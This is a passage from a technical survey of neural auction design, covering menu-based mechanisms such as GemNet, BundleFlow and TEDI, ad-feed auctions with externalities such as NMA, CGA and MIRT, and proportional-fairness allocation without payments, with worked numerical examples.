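AMenuNet earned nearly as much revenue as RegretNet, and more in the largest case. CITransNet, the stronger successor of RegretNet, earned 2 to 6 percent more than AMenuNet in these three auctions, though some of this gap may come from its remaining regret.

The bonuses and the learned menu both contribute to revenue. In an auction with five bidders and two items whose values move in opposite directions, setting all bonuses to zero cut revenue from 0.755 to 0.336. With two bidders and three items, replacing the learned menu with all 27 deterministic allocations lowered revenue from 1.311 to 1.276. Duan and colleagues also found that in the two-bidder, five-item auction, one of the menu entries chosen most often was the empty allocation with a large bonus, which acts as a reserve price, as in the one-item example.

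The transformer accepts any number of bidders and items, but a trained network transfers better to larger auctions than to smaller ones. A network trained on two bidders and five items earned 2.203 with ten items, more than separate Myerson auctions (2.140) but less than a network trained on ten items (2.394). The same network earned only 0.121 with two items, while one trained on two items earned 0.44.

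### Optimal auctions outside the class

The best truthful auction may not be an affine maximiser. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser if participants may attach any value, positive or negative, to any outcome, including what other people receive. His theorem does not apply to the auctions here, because bidders care only about their own items and never mind getting more. Lavi and co-authors later showed that truthful auctions meeting some further conditions are "almost" affine maximisers in a technical sense. Neither result establishes how much revenue is lost by considering only affine maximisers.

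Even with a single item, an affine maximiser can earn less than the optimal auction. Myerson's optimal auction sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive. A bidder with value v has virtual value v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that her value lies below v and f is its density. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0, 1], and bidder 2's is the higher of two such draws. Their virtual values are 2v₁ − 1 and 1.5v₂ − 1/(2v₂). If bidder 2's value is 0.8, bidder 1 should win when hers is above 0.7875. As bidder 2's value varies, this threshold traces a curve. An affine maximiser compares w₁v₁ plus a bonus with w₂v₂ plus a bonus, so its threshold is always a straight line and can only approximate the optimal one.

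The loss is small here because the curve is close to straight. In other cases there is no loss, such as with three bidders whose values follow the same exponential distribution with mean 3. The virtual value is then v − 3, so a bonus of 3 for keeping the item reproduces Myerson's auction. AMenuNet earned 2.738 in that setting, compared with an optimum of 2.749. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, truthful revenue is at most 0.892, so the affine maximiser earning 0.871 is at most 2.4 percent below the optimum.

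### GemNet: a menu for each bidder

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) removes the restriction by giving each bidder her own menu of lotteries and prices, which a network computes from the other bidders' bids. This is the general form of the price-list argument. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that an auction is truthful if each bidder's menu does not depend on her own bid and she receives her best option from it, and that every truthful auction can be written this way. GemNet can therefore represent auctions that an affine maximiser cannot.

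It also brings back the problem that two bidders choosing separately can choose the same item. Affine maximisers avoid this by choosing one joint allocation. Suppose two bidders can each buy an item at 90 percent of the other's bid, and they bid 0.50 and 0.52. The first faces a price of 0.468 and the second a price of 0.45. Each price is below that bidder's own bid, so both buy the item.

In training, a softmax over each bidder's own menu replaces her choice, and a penalty in the loss discourages choices that together sell more than one unit of an item. The penalty cannot rule out every such conflict, so after training Wang and colleagues lay a grid over the possible values. At each grid point, an integer programme changes prices so that each bidder's best option is compatible with the others' choices and beats her remaining options by a safety margin.

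A large enough margin at a grid point guarantees that the chosen option remains the best one for nearby bids. If a bidder's value for one item changes by 0.05, the utility difference between two options at fixed prices changes by at most 0.05. Prices also change with the other bids, but only at a limited rate. The finished auction uses exact choices, is exactly truthful and never oversells.

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, GemNet's revenue with two bidders and two items is 0.876, slightly above the 0.868 of the lottery menus. With three bidders and two items, they report 1.079 for GemNet, above the 1.063 that Duan and colleagues give for separate Myerson auctions. Wang and colleagues report that GemNet also recovers an auction that Andrew Yao proved optimal, one of the very few such results for multiple bidders.

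The grid limits the method to small auctions. With five levels per value, an auction with two bidders and two items needs 625 grid points, and one with three bidders and three items needs almost two million.

### BundleFlow: menus of bundles for one bidder

All the menus so far list a probability for each item. This is enough when a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for its items, but not when items are worth more together. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $10 and a single shoe is worth nothing, and an option includes each shoe with probability one half. The option is worth $5 if the shoes always come together and nothing if exactly one always comes. For such bidders, the menu has to specify probabilities for whole bundles, and 50 items form about 10¹⁵ bundles.

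*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) handles this for a single bidder. Each menu entry holds a few points, eight by default, in a space with one coordinate per item, and each point has a probability. A learned flow moves each point along a smooth path towards a corner of the space, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. Rounding the end point gives a bundle, so by default an entry is a lottery over at most eight bundles. Training first fits the flow, which all entries share, so that it carries points to corners. It then fixes the flow and adjusts the points, probabilities and prices to raise revenue.

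The soft choice is again a softmax over the entries, with τ falling from 1,000 to 5 in a setting where revenue is in the hundreds. When the mechanism is used, the bidder gets exactly her best entry. An empty entry with a price of zero protects her from a loss.

The tests used CATS, a standard generator of bids on bundles, and menus of 5,000 entries for up to 100 items and 20,000 for more. For 50 to 150 items, Wang and colleagues report that BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times the revenue of their baselines. The highest ratio, 604 to 270, is against the weakest baseline, a version of RochetNet that draws each item independently. In most settings with 50 items, the best baseline offers a menu of very large bundles and learns only the prices. Across the settings with 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 11 to 41 percent more than the best baseline in each. With 10 items, it earned 3 to 9 percent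 less than the best baseline, which could list all 1,024 bundles.

Revenue in one 50-item setting fell from 590 to 279 when each menu entry held one bundle instead of two. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to lotteries, but the fall reflects poor training more than the value of lotteries. A one-bundle menu could have offered a single price for all the items together, which earned 319 there, or the menu of large bundles, which earned 460.

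The formula for an entry's value is also questionable, because it multiplies each point's probability by the factor by which the flow changes density near that point. That correction is right for a continuous distribution, but moving a single point does not change its probability. As printed, the formula does not ensure that the resulting weights in an entry add up to one. If the software follows it without rescaling, some entries would count as more or less than a full lottery, and the revenue figures would be wrong.

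In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Wang and colleagues extend the method to 500 items. It still can't handle several bidders, because GemNet's price adjustment would need a grid over every bidder's values for all bundles, and that grid grows exponentially with the number of possible bundles.

### TEDI: a price function instead of a list

A finite menu can need many entries even when the optimal auction is simple. Suppose one buyer values each of ten goods at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The seller does best by charging 1 for each good, but writing this rule as a menu takes 1,024 entries, one for each bundle. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a function that sets a price for every possible vector of probabilities of receiving each good. In this example, where the optimal expected revenue is 5, its system, TEDI,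 earned 4.913 and a finite menu earned 4.057.

Each participant has a price function that depends on the others' reports but not on her own, so the price-list argument still applies. The network that computes it is convex in the probabilities, so the price of a mixture of two options is never above the weighted average of their prices. Requiring convexity loses no generality, because any truthful mechanism can be reproduced with convex price functions. Convexity also makes each participant's utility concave, so a standard solver can find her best choice when the mechanism runs. The mechanism is truthful up to the solver's precision.

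TEDI cannot compute a softmax over infinitely many options during training, so it samples options x with density proportional to exp(utility of x / τ). It uses Langevin sampling, which starts each draw from the one used in the previous training step and moves it toward higher utility for the participant, with some added noise. As τ falls, the draws concentrate on the participant's best option.

The gradient then has two parts. One is the average slope of revenue with the draws held fixed. The other is the covariance between revenue and the slope of utility divided by τ, which captures how the draws shift when prices change. For one buyer who can buy any probability x of a good at a price p per unit, the formula gives

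slope of revenue in p = (average of x) − (p/τ) × (variance of x)

The first term is the extra money from purchases that still happen, and the second is the loss from purchases that shrink. If the buyer's value and the price are both 0.6 and τ = 0.05, x is uniform between 0 and 1, so the slope is 0.5 − 12 × 1/12 = −0.5, and training lowers the price. The covariance captures the effect of an outcome that switches, which the averaged slopes in the first-price auction left out. TEDI estimates the covariance from two independent draws for each participant.

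Ma and colleagues tested TEDI on goods that the seller can copy, such as software, which removes the risk of overselling. The seller pays either 1 to create a good or 0.5 for each copy. All values below are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the figures show profit.

| Participants × goods | Cost | TEDI | GemNet, adapted | Lottery affine maximiser, adapted | Each good sold separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
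| 3 × 2 | 1 per good | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 |
| 3 × 10 | 1 per good | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.205 | 1.302 |
| 3 × 30 | 1 per good | 5.877 | 5.202 | 5.129 | 3.906 |
| 3 × 30 | 0.5 per copy | 7.188 | 2.165 | 0.398 | 5.622 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 per copy | 7.314 | 4.683 | below 0 | 6.254 |

TEDI had the highest profit of any truthful method in ten of the thirteen settings. In some settings, selling the goods one at a time earned several times as much as the adapted menu methods, which suggests that their menus were too short and that their training also failed. Ma and colleagues note that some runs got stuck at selling nothing, which avoids a loss when production costs money. They tuned GemNet's hyperparameters but gave the lottery affine maximiser the same ones as TEDI.

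The comparison with separate sales is more reliable. TEDI earned 28 percent more than separate sales in the last setting with 30 goods, and 17 percent more with ten participants. But with three participants, ten goods worth 0 or 1 each and a cost of 1 per good, separate sales earned 6.25 and TEDI 5.81. Training took 29 minutes of GPU time for three participants and ten goods, and 49 minutes for 30 goods.

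For items that exist only once, separate price functions would cause the same collisions as separate menus, and TEDI has no step to prevent them. For this case, Ma and colleagues propose returning to the affine maximiser and computing its bonuses with a convex network. The auction would still choose one joint allocation, but from a continuous range.

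## Ads that affect one another: choosing among whole page layouts

Deep Neural Auction scores each ad and sorts the scores. This works well if an ad's click rate depends only on the ad and its slot. In practice, the click rate also depends on the neighbouring ads and posts, an effect economists call an externality. The auction then has to compare complete page layouts, as an affine maximiser compares complete outcomes.

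Suppose a food delivery page has two slots and three ads to choose from. Pizza shop A bids $1.00 a click, pizza shop B bids $0.90 and drinks shop C bids $0.60. Alone on the page, each would get 10 clicks per 100 views. Two pizza ads compete for the same users, and the drinks ad does best below a pizza ad.

| Layout (top slot, second slot) | Clicks per 100 views | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
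| A, B | 8, 4 | $11.60 |
| B, A | 8, 4 | $11.20 |
| A, C | 10, 9 | $15.40 |
| C, A | 6, 9 | $12.60 |
| B, C | 10, 9 | $14.40 |
| C, B | 6, 9 | $11.70 |

GSP would score the ads at 10, 9 and 6 and show A above B, a page worth a quarter less than the best one. Better scores for single ads would not fix this, because B is worth $9.00 when shown above C but only $3.60 when shown below A. The auction has to choose a page using click rates that depend on which page it chooses.

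On Taobao's logs, Zhu and colleagues compared click models by how often they rank a clicked ad above an unclicked one. A model that sees each ad alone does so 73.7 percent of the time. Adding the set of candidate ads raises this to 73.9 percent, and adding the final order of the page raises it to 74.8 percent. In *Deep Automated Mechanism Design for Integrating Ad Auction and Allocation in Feed*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a larger increase at Meituan, from 64.9 to 70.8 percent, but their single-ad model also ignored the ad's position.

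The number of possible layouts grows very fast with the number of ads and slots. At Taobao, about 50 ads reach the final auction and compete for about five slots, which gives 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46, or about 254 million, ordered lists for each page request.

### Why the search has to be exact

Externalities can also prevent an auction from being truthful. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for outdoor equipment that sits just below a friend's post about hiking. If the advertiser raises its bid, the platform may move the ad to a higher slot, away from the post, where it gets fewer clicks. No payment rule can make such an auction truthful, because truthfulness requires that an ad's clicks never fall when its bid rises.

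Choosing the layout with the highest total value avoids the problem. Suppose an advertiser raises its bid from b to b′ and the best layout changes from X to Y. Let q be the advertiser's clicks in a layout and R the value of everything else on the page. Since X was best at the old bid and Y is best at the new one,

b × q(X) + R(X) ≥ b × q(Y) + R(Y)

b′ × q(Y) + R(Y) ≥ b′ × q(X) + R(X)

Adding these gives (b′ − b) × (q(Y) − q(X)) ≥ 0, so the clicks cannot fall as the bid rises. Zhu and colleagues prove the same result for virtual values. The revenue-maximising truthful auction therefore picks the layout with the highest total virtual value, as Myerson's single-item auction picks the bidder with the highest virtual value.

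VCG payments also work for layouts. In the example, A pays $14.40 − $5.40 = $9.00 per 100 views, or $0.90 a click. C pays $11.60 − $10.00 = $1.60 per 100 views, or about $0.18 a click, because it displaces B, which would have been worth $3.60, but brings A two extra clicks worth $2.00.

The guarantee fails if the platform shortens the search in a way that depends on the bids. Suppose it considers only layouts of the two highest bidders. C then gets nothing if it bids honestly. If C bids $0.95 instead, it replaces B in the shortlist, wins the second slot and pays $1.60 for nine clicks worth $5.40 to it, a gain of $3.80. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that essentially every reasonable heuristic for auctions of bundles loses truthfulness when combined with VCG payments, and extends the result to affine maximisers.

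### NMA: a soft sort of ad lists

Liao and colleagues handled the problem at Meituan by listing every layout. Their system, NMA, fills four slots from 20 candidate ads, which gives 116,280 ordered lists. A click model reads each list together with the unpaid ("organic") items on the page and predicts q_i, the click rate of each ad i in that list. The score of a list is

score(list) = Σ μ_i × b_i × q_i(list)

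where b_i is the bid and μ_i is a weight from a small network that reads the ad's features but not its bid. The highest-scoring list wins. NMA is therefore an affine maximiser with learned weights and no bonuses, and it divides each payment by the ad's predicted click rate to get a price per click. The payment rule comes from *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (2014), which used a simpler click model where only the ads above an ad affect it. The payment can be negative. If C brought A four extra clicks instead of two, the platform would pay C $0.40.

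For training, NMA applies NeuralSort to the scores of whole lists. The main loss is

−Σ P_1(list) × revenue(list)

where P_1 is the top row of the soft sort, the share of each list in first place. Only one list appears on the page, so the main loss needs a soft choice and not a full ranking. With τ = 1 and all weights equal to 1, the top row gives the three best layouts in the example shares of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.001, while an ordinary softmax gives 0.67, 0.25 and 0.04.

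The lower rows are used only in an auxiliary loss, which trains the network to rank the lists by total value. With 116,280 lists the full matrix would have 13.5 billion entries, so using these rows is practical only if training uses far fewer lists.

The auxiliary loss also compensates for a weakness in the main loss. A losing list has no real price, but Liao and colleagues apply the payment formula to every list. For the layout A, B, the formula gives $18.20 of revenue, although the two ads' bids there are worth only $11.60. The main loss can therefore favour bad lists. In tests on Meituan's logs, removing the auxiliary loss raised revenue by 3.0 percent and cut the total value to advertisers by 6.6 percent.

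On the same logs, the full system earned 12.6 percent more revenue than GSP, 4.6 percent more than Deep Neural Auction and 21 percent more than VCG. It kept 96.6 percent of the total value that VCG achieves, compared with 90.4 percent for GSP. Much of the gain comes from the click model. Replacing it with single-ad predictions cut revenue by 7.6 percent, and replacing the learned weights and the soft sort with the older weighted VCG cut revenue by 3.9 percent.

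Liao and colleagues tested truthfulness by multiplying one bid at a time by factors from 0.1 to 1.9. No advertiser gained from the change, as theory predicts for an affine maximiser that considers every layout. They leave strict truthfulness in more complex auctions as an open problem. For larger pools of ads, they replace the full list of layouts with a heuristic generator, and the truthfulness guarantee then depends on whether the generator uses the bids.

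### One ad among organic posts

Li and colleagues, also at Meituan, studied pages with one ad and several organic items. Platforms usually run GSP first and then choose the ad's position using the price the winner pays. Raising its bid doesn't change that price, so the winner cannot get a better position that way. If the platform used the bid instead, the winner could raise its bid to get the top position without paying more.

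Their mechanism, MIAA, chooses the ad and its position together. With n candidate ads and m positions (at most five in practice), there are only m × n layouts, so the system can check them all. The organic items keep their order. Only the ad in the layout has a bid, so the score is

score(X) = μ_i × b_i × q_i(X) + λ(X)

where i is the ad in layout X. The bonus λ(X) comes from a second network that reads the whole layout, including the predicted clicks and sales of the organic items. The ad pays the affine maximiser's price, again converted to a price per click.

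In training, a softmax over the m × n scores gives each layout a probability Pr(X), and the loss is

−Σ Pr(X) × (revenue(X) + α × sales(X))

Here α sets how much the platform values sales relative to advertising revenue. Li and colleagues set the revenue of every losing layout to zero. This avoids the inflated figures that NMA's formula can produce, but it biases the revenue term towards the layout that already wins, whether or not another layout would have earned more. The sales term avoids this bias because every layout has predicted sales.

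On Meituan's logs, MIAA raised predicted revenue by 15.6 percent and predicted sales by 10.5 percent over GSP with the ad in a fixed position. A rival auction that ignores sales raised revenue by 19.8 percent but lowered sales by 1.1 percent. These figures are predictions from a click and sales model, because the logs show only the pages that users saw. MIAA also trains on predictions of the same kind.

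### CGA and NGA: generating the page

Taobao cannot list 254 million layouts within its time limit, so Zhu and colleagues trained a network to write a good one directly. Their system, the Contextual Generative Auction (CGA), has three parts:

- **Generator.** It reads all the candidate ads and fills the slots one at a time. Each choice depends on the ads already placed, and an ad's virtual value always raises its chance of selection.
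- **Evaluator.** It reads a finished list and multiplies each ad's stand-alone click rate by a correction between 0 and 2.
- **Payment network.** It outputs the fraction of its bid that each winner pays per click.

The evaluator trains first, on recorded clicks. The generator then learns by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no derivative of the auction. The generator samples a list, the evaluator scores it, and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. The reward r_i of ad i is the total virtual value of the list minus the total with ad i removed, and the loss is

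−Σ r_i × log z_i

where z_i is the probability with which the generator picked the ad. If bids stand in for virtual values in the pizza example, C earns a reward of 15.40 − 10.00 = 5.40 below A, and B earns only 11.60 − 10.00 = 1.60. The generator therefore learns to put the drinks ad there, although B's bid is higher.

The exact truthful price per click is

b − (1/q(b)) × ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to b

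where q(t) is the click rate the ad would get if it bid t. Computing this would mean rerunning the generator and the evaluator at many lower bids for every winner. The payment network approximates the price instead, and trains with RegretNet's penalty after the other two networks are fixed.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the generator and the payment network end to end, revenue fell by 6.5 percent and measured regret rose from 2.1 to 10.5 percent of the advertisers' utility. They suggest that end-to-end training makes a good allocation harder to find because the revenue gradient has to pass through the payment network before it reaches the generator.

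With 30 ads and three slots there are only 24,360 possible lists, so Zhu and colleagues could compare CGA with the optimal auction. CGA earned about 95 percent of the optimal revenue. Its regret was 2.1 percent when advertisers' values were uniformly distributed and 3.7 percent when they were exponentially distributed. The optimal auction is exactly truthful, so the 5 percent loss in this test comes from CGA's approximations of the search and the payments, not from the truthfulness requirement. Both auctions require knowledge of how each advertiser's values are distributed. Replacing virtual values with plain bids in the generator's reward reduced CGA's revenue by 2.6 percent.

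Zheng and colleagues built NGA, the Non-autoregressive Generative Auction, to make this approach faster and to include organic posts. Its generator scores every item for every position at once instead of generating the page item by item. A quick search then assembles up to 20 candidate pages that obey the platform's rules, such as limits on ad density. Organic items keep their relative order. The evaluator predicts clicks, purchases and payments for each page in parallel, and NGA chooses the page with the highest combined revenue and orders. In offline tests with ten positions, NGA earned 2.2 percent more revenue than CGA, and its measured regret was 2.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for CGA.

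Later auctions from Meituan keep the regret penalty and choose among more options. *EGA-V2* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates the ad's picture along with its position, but has been tested only offline. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a shop and a brand bid together for the same slot. Both systems are only approximately truthful.

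### MIRT: candidate pages chosen before the bids arrive

In both CGA and NGA the generator reads the bids, so an advertiser can influence which pages the system considers. Elahi and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Chicago and Meta, remove that influence. Their system, the Maximal-in-Range Transformer (MIRT), works in four steps:

1. A transformer reads the features of the ads and posts, but not the bids, and writes a set of K different feeds.
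2. The advertisers' bids arrive.
3. The auction computes the total value of each feed in the set and shows the best one.
4. Each advertiser pays the VCG price, computed within the set.

The set of layouts is a menu that does not depend on the bids, so the truthfulness argument for affine maximisers applies, with all weights equal to 1 and no bonuses. VCG prices within the set are never negative, because the calculation of each advertiser's price sets its bid to zero rather than removing its ad.

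MIRT orders ads and organic posts together, which CGA and NGA do not. Its standard test puts 6 of 10 ads and 18 posts into a feed, which allows about 10²⁶ feeds, and the set holds at most 512 of them. The transformer has to write good feeds without knowing who will bid high. Training therefore rewards the set as a whole:

reward(set) = average over sampled bids of (value of the best feed in the set at those bids)

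A feed adds to this reward only if it is the best in its set for some combination of bids, such as when one particular advertiser bids high. Training therefore favours sets whose feeds win under different bids. The program samples eight combinations of bids and eight sets for each page request, and compares the reward of each set with the average of the other seven. Policy gradient then makes the feeds in the better sets more likely. The choice of the best feed needs no relaxation, because it enters training only through the reward.

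Elahi and colleagues compared MIRT with their own versions of CGA and NGA, extended to reorder organic posts. The table shows averages over simulated page requests. The last column shows how much advertisers could gain by misreporting, as a share of their utility.

| Auction | Total value | Advertisers' part of the value | Payments | Gain from misreporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 32 random feeds | 27.16 | 8.22 | 2.05 | 0 |
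| Best of 32 greedy feeds, built without bids | 30.71 | 9.96 | 1.44 | 0 |
| MIRT, 32 feeds | 32.02 | 11.47 | 2.26 | 0 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | 32.50 | 11.94 | 2.80 | 0 |
| CGA | 31.08 | 10.17 | 3.13 | 10.5% |
| NGA | 31.10 | 10.22 | 2.41 | 11.2% |

With 256 feeds, MIRT created 4.6 percent more total value than CGA and collected 10 percent less in payments. It also beat the 32.21 reached by a search that reads the bids and keeps the eight best partial feeds at each step. The advantage shrank on longer feeds. With 36 positions, MIRT fell slightly below both CGA and NGA when it used 32 feeds, and was only 1 to 2 percent ahead with 256. Its payments there were 4.02, against 6.48 for CGA and 6.76 for NGA.

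The payment comparison assumes that advertisers bid honestly. This favours CGA and NGA, because advertisers who can gain 10 percent by misreporting have a reason to misreport. MIRT's payments also depend on the distribution of bids, and with 256 feeds they exceeded CGA's under three of the four distributions tested. In a separate test, Elahi and colleagues trained MIRT on virtual values to raise revenue, and its payments came close to those of CGA and NGA.

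The 10 percent figure is three to five times what Zhu and colleagues measured for CGA. The setting is harder because the feeds are eight times as long and the organic posts can move too. Elahi and colleagues tuned the regret penalty and found that reducing regret any further hurt performance, but they concede that other settings might do better. Both figures come from a grid of bids, so they are lower bounds.

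All of MIRT's tests use simulated users. In the standard simulation, a closely related post directly above an ad raises the ad's click rate by up to 50 percent. MIRT with 256 feeds also created the most value under six other versions of this effect, but nobody has yet reported how it performs on real traffic.

### What each design gives up

The other four systems have run live, each on a small share of a platform's traffic:

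| System | Where the layouts come from | Compared with | Revenue per display | Clicks per display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMA, one month | Every order of 4 out of 20 ads | GSP | +10.9% | +6.4% |
| MIAA, two months | One ad in every position | GSP, fixed position | +11.3% | not given |
| CGA, one week | A network that reads the bids | Deep Neural Auction | +3.2% | +1.4% |
| NGA, period not given | A network that reads the bids | CGA, fixed ad slots | +1.9% | +1.6% |

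MIAA also raised sales by 7.4 percent. The larger gains of NMA and MIAA were measured against GSP, the weakest baseline in the table, so they do not show that these are better auctions. NMA's revenue advantage over Deep Neural Auction was only 4.6 percent offline, similar to CGA's live result. CGA added 3 milliseconds to each page request, and NGA's response time was 6.5 percent shorter than CGA's.

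NMA and MIAA are truthful because they search every possible layout, which limits them to small pools of ads or to a single ad per page. CGA and NGA handle larger pages in real time, but advertisers can still gain somewhat by misreporting. MIRT is truthful on long feeds, but its set of candidates may not include the best page for the bids it receives, and in some settings the platform earns much less revenue.

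Like those of Deep Neural Auction, these live tests do not show how advertisers would change their bids. Li and colleagues point out that theirs divided users, not advertisers, into groups.

Even the truthful designs depend on the click model. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, so the platform divides the VCG payment by the predicted click rate. The advertiser's real utility from a layout is then

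(true click rate / predicted click rate) × (value per click × predicted click rate − VCG payment)

If the model's click predictions are off by the same factor in every layout, truthful bidding is still an advertiser's best strategy. If the error varies between layouts, an advertiser may gain by misreporting its value to steer the auction towards a layout whose clicks the model underestimates. Li and colleagues found that their layout model's average predictions were within about 2 percent of actual clicks at each of the four positions, but predictions for single ads may be further off. NMA's test of truthfulness cannot detect gains from misreporting caused by prediction errors, because it relies on the same predictions. MIRT's simulation cannot either, because there the platform knows the true click rates.

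All five systems define truthfulness for utility maximisers, but VCG payments do not make truthful bidding optimal for value maximisers, who want as many clicks as possible within their limit. Take a page with no externalities, slots of 200 and 100 clicks, and bids of $5, $4 and $2 per click. If the bidder with a $4 limit bids truthfully, she wins the second slot for $200. If she bids above $5, she gets the top slot for $700, or $3.50 a click, which is still under her limit. Her profit falls from $200 to $100, but a value maximiser would prefer this because she gets twice as many clicks. Zhu and colleagues model Taobao's advertisers as utility maximisers, whereas Deep Neural Auction is designed for value maximisers.

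## Proportional fairness solved inside a network: allocation without payments

A company that divides GPU hours among its teams, or a charity that hands out food, cannot charge the recipients, so it loses the main tool for stopping them from gaining by lying. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for resources that can be split into any fraction. Its network, RPF-Net, ends in a layer that solves a small fairness problem for every set of reports. The Sinkhorn layer also solves an optimisation problem, but its training backpropagates through every iteration. RPF-Net uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the finished solution and works for a much wider class of problems.

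### Proportional fairness and how to exploit it

Agent i gets value v_im from each unit of resource m, up to a demand of x_im units, and nothing from units beyond that. The supplier has b_m units of resource m and asks the agents for their values and demands.

Maximising the sum of utilities could give everything to one agent, while maximising the lowest utility can waste resources on an agent who gets little from them. Proportional fairness lies in between. It maximises the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

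maximise Σ w_i × log(v_i1 × a_i1 + … + v_iM × a_iM), where 0 ≤ a_im ≤ x_im and the amounts of resource m add up to at most b_m

The weights w_i set priorities and equal 1 below. A logarithm responds to percentage changes, so the programme moves resources from one agent to another as long as the receiver gains a larger percentage than the giver loses. Proportional fairness is the standard rule for sharing network bandwidth (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012, *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*).

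An agent gains nothing by doubling all its reported values, because this only adds a constant to the objective. But it can gain by misstating its values relative to one another. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, two agents share two resources, with one unit of each available. Agent 1 values them at 1 and 0.5 per unit, and agent 2 at 1 and 0.25. The table shows what happens when agent 1 understates its value for resource 2.

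| Agent 1's reported value for resource 2 | Agent 1 receives (resource 1, resource 2) | Agent 1's true utility | Agent 2's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.30, 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.35, 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| just above 0.25 | 0.375, 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| just below 0.25 | 0.625, 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The programme equalises the two reported utilities here. If agent 1 understates its value for resource 2, which it gets anyway, it looks worse off than it is and receives more of resource 1. This can raise its true utility by up to 17 percent. If it understates the value too much, resource 2 goes to agent 2 and agent 1 loses by misreporting.

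### Withholding resources instead of charging money

Cole and colleagues found a truthful alternative, the partial allocation mechanism. It computes the proportionally fair allocation, computes it again without agent i, and lets agent i keep only a fraction f_i of its fair bundle:

f_i = (product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities without i)

In the example, agent 2 gets 0.75 when agent 1 is present and would get 1.25 alone, so agent 1 keeps 0.75/1.25 = 60 percent of its bundle and the supplier discards the rest. Agent 1 then has a utility of 0.45. The best lie from the table now gives agent 1 only half of 0.875, or 0.4375.

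The proof works like the one for VCG, with multiplication in place of addition. The denominator of f_i does not depend on agent i's report, so agent i's final utility is proportional to its true utility times the product of the others' utilities. Proportional fairness maximises this product when agent i reports honestly. The discarded resources act as a payment that nobody receives, which economists call "money burning".

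With n equally weighted agents, each keeps at least ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1) of its fair utility. This bound is one half for two agents and falls towards 1/e, or 37 percent, as n grows. In the example, the supplier discards 44 percent of its resources. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its fair utility, so a designer cannot have both truthfulness and full Nash welfare without payments. This upper limit is 75 percent for two agents and approaches 50 percent as n grows.

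Cole and colleagues' proof assumes that a fraction f of a bundle is worth f times as much as the whole, which is not true under Zeng and colleagues' demand limits. Suppose two agents with demands of 0.3 and 1 share one unit of a single resource. If agent 1 reports its demand honestly, its fair share is 0.3 and it keeps 70 percent of that, or 0.21. If it claims a demand of 0.5, its fair share is 0.5 and it keeps half, or 0.25, all of which it can use. It gains because the mechanism withholds units that it never wanted. So partial allocation is not exactly truthful when agents can overstate their demands, although Zeng and colleagues treat it as if it were.

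### Differentiating through an optimisation problem

An optimisation layer takes numbers from the network, uses them in an optimisation problem, and outputs the solution. There is usually no formula for the solution, but it has to satisfy a set of equations from which the gradient can be found.

For example, a small layer can take two numbers z₁ and z₂ and return the point (a₁, a₂) closest to (z₁, z₂) with a₁ + a₂ = 1 and no negative entries. This is the sparsemax that Curry and colleagues used to certify auctions.

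The equations are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They give each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution. While a₁ and a₂ are both positive, only the total constraint pushes, with multiplier ν, and the conditions are

a₁ − z₁ + ν = 0

a₂ − z₂ + ν = 0

a₁ + a₂ = 1

For z = (0.8, 0.4) the solution is a = (0.7, 0.3) with ν = 0.1. If z changes slightly, a and ν must change so that all three equations still hold. Writing da₁ for a small change in a₁, and so on, this means

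da₁ + dν = dz₁

da₂ + dν = dz₂

da₁ + da₂ = 0

These equations are linear even when the original problem is not. Setting dz₁ = 1 and dz₂ = 0 gives dν = 0.5, da₁ = 0.5 and da₂ = −0.5. Repeating this for z₂ completes the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input:

| | Change in z₁ | Change in z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in a₁ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in a₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

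The implicit function theorem justifies this step. If the linear system has a unique solution, the output changes smoothly with the input, and solving the system gives the derivative.

Backpropagation can find the gradient for both inputs by solving one linear system, without computing the whole Jacobian. The system has the transposed matrix on the left and g₁, g₂ and 0 on the right, where g₁ and g₂ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The resulting gradient is ((g₁ − g₂)/2, (g₂ − g₁)/2). A layer with a thousand inputs also needs only one such solve, however many steps the solver took to find the solution.

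Inequality constraints add one condition each. For a₁ ≥ 0 with multiplier μ₁, the condition is μ₁ × a₁ = 0, and its small changes satisfy

μ₁ × da₁ + a₁ × dμ₁ = 0

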